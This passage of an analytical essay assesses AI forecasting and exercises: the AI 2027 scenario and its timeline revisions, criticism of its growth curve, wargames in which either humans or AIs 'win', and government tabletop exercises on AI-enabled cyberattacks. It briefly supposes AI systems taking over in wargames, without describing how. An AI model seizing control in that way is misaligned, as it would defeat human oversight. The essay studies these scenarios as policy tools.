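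The games probably produced moves that a single writer would miss. But a game can't test a scenario, although a reader may take "informed by wargames" to mean that one did. One player has described two later games by the same group. The results followed largely from which country the organisers had decided would be sensible. In the first game, a worried and competent American government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country, with less power to make others stop, and the AIs won easily.

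The most senior known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance, who told a *New York Times* interviewer in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Some people concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade him, while others were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Both reactions concern the attention the scenario received, since Vance did not describe any decision it had changed.

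Critics have mostly attacked the forecasts behind the story. The blogger titotal objected to a growth curve in which each doubling of AI's abilities takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take only 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. The curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AI can now do tasks that take a person a minute or a day, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve. This is a strong objection to the calculation, but a forecast made with a poor method can still be roughly right.

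The forecasters later conceded part of the point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that extrapolating the length of tasks has "huge weaknesses", and that disagreement about the curve leads to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.4 times as fast, the forecasters take the extra 0.4 and estimate how quickly it doubles. If it doubles every six months, it will reach 1.6 after a year, making programmers 2.6 times as fast.

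Their dates have moved in both directions:

- When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI that matches humans generally, though their median estimates were somewhat later.
- Around the end of 2025, they expected AI to do research autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*.
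- In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought forward his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, as reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In November 2026, all the forecasters expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

These milestones aren't identical, so the dates are only roughly comparable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the latest change in response to METR's November assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that AI is now speeding up research as much as it does in the scenario five months from now.

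The forecasters deserve credit for publishing revisions that first made their original title look wrong and later made it look less wrong, and it is reasonable for them to respond to measurements. But an official who began a five-year plan based on the longer forecast would have had to rewrite it within a year. A plan tied to what AI can do, rather than to dates, would need fewer changes. The revisions concern only the speed of progress, not the chance of a takeover.

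The group's next project was closer to a decision someone could make. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) announced a scenario about how the US government should act, along with recommended policies, and the group published the result, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. The method tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. For example, a proposal to pause AI development has to work in a story where a rival country refuses to take part. Writing the story is a good way to find gaps in a policy, but a writer who likes the policy can also have the rival country change its mind.

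### Exercises that governments helped to run

The clearest link between an AI exercise and a published result comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It held two tabletop exercises with companies in 2024 on security incidents involving AI, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The agency had announced the playbook before the first exercise, so the exercises didn't prompt it, but they probably influenced its contents. The result was modest, since the playbook is voluntary and concerns ordinary cybersecurity more than loss of control over AI.

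The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed exercises with RAND Europe and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials per country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional state-backed AI model, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released a model that was equally capable, had few safeguards and could be downloaded by anyone, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

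Officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance for declaring a crisis, independent experts who could test models, a review of how exposed critical systems were, and faster ways to work with other countries.

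These exercises meet more of the conditions than most. The participants were serving officials, and several of their requests are for decisions a ministry could make next year. The scenario didn't require anyone to believe in an AI takeover, which may have made it easier to take seriously. But this also means the exercises tested no plan for a takeover.

The organisers are again the only source, and Exercise Alice did not get much further than a list of priorities. Governments often keep security planning secret, so outsiders may have trouble learning what happens next, and silence would not prove that nobody had acted. A member of one of the three parliaments could still ask which official is responsible for the crisis threshold, how much money they have and when they will finish it.
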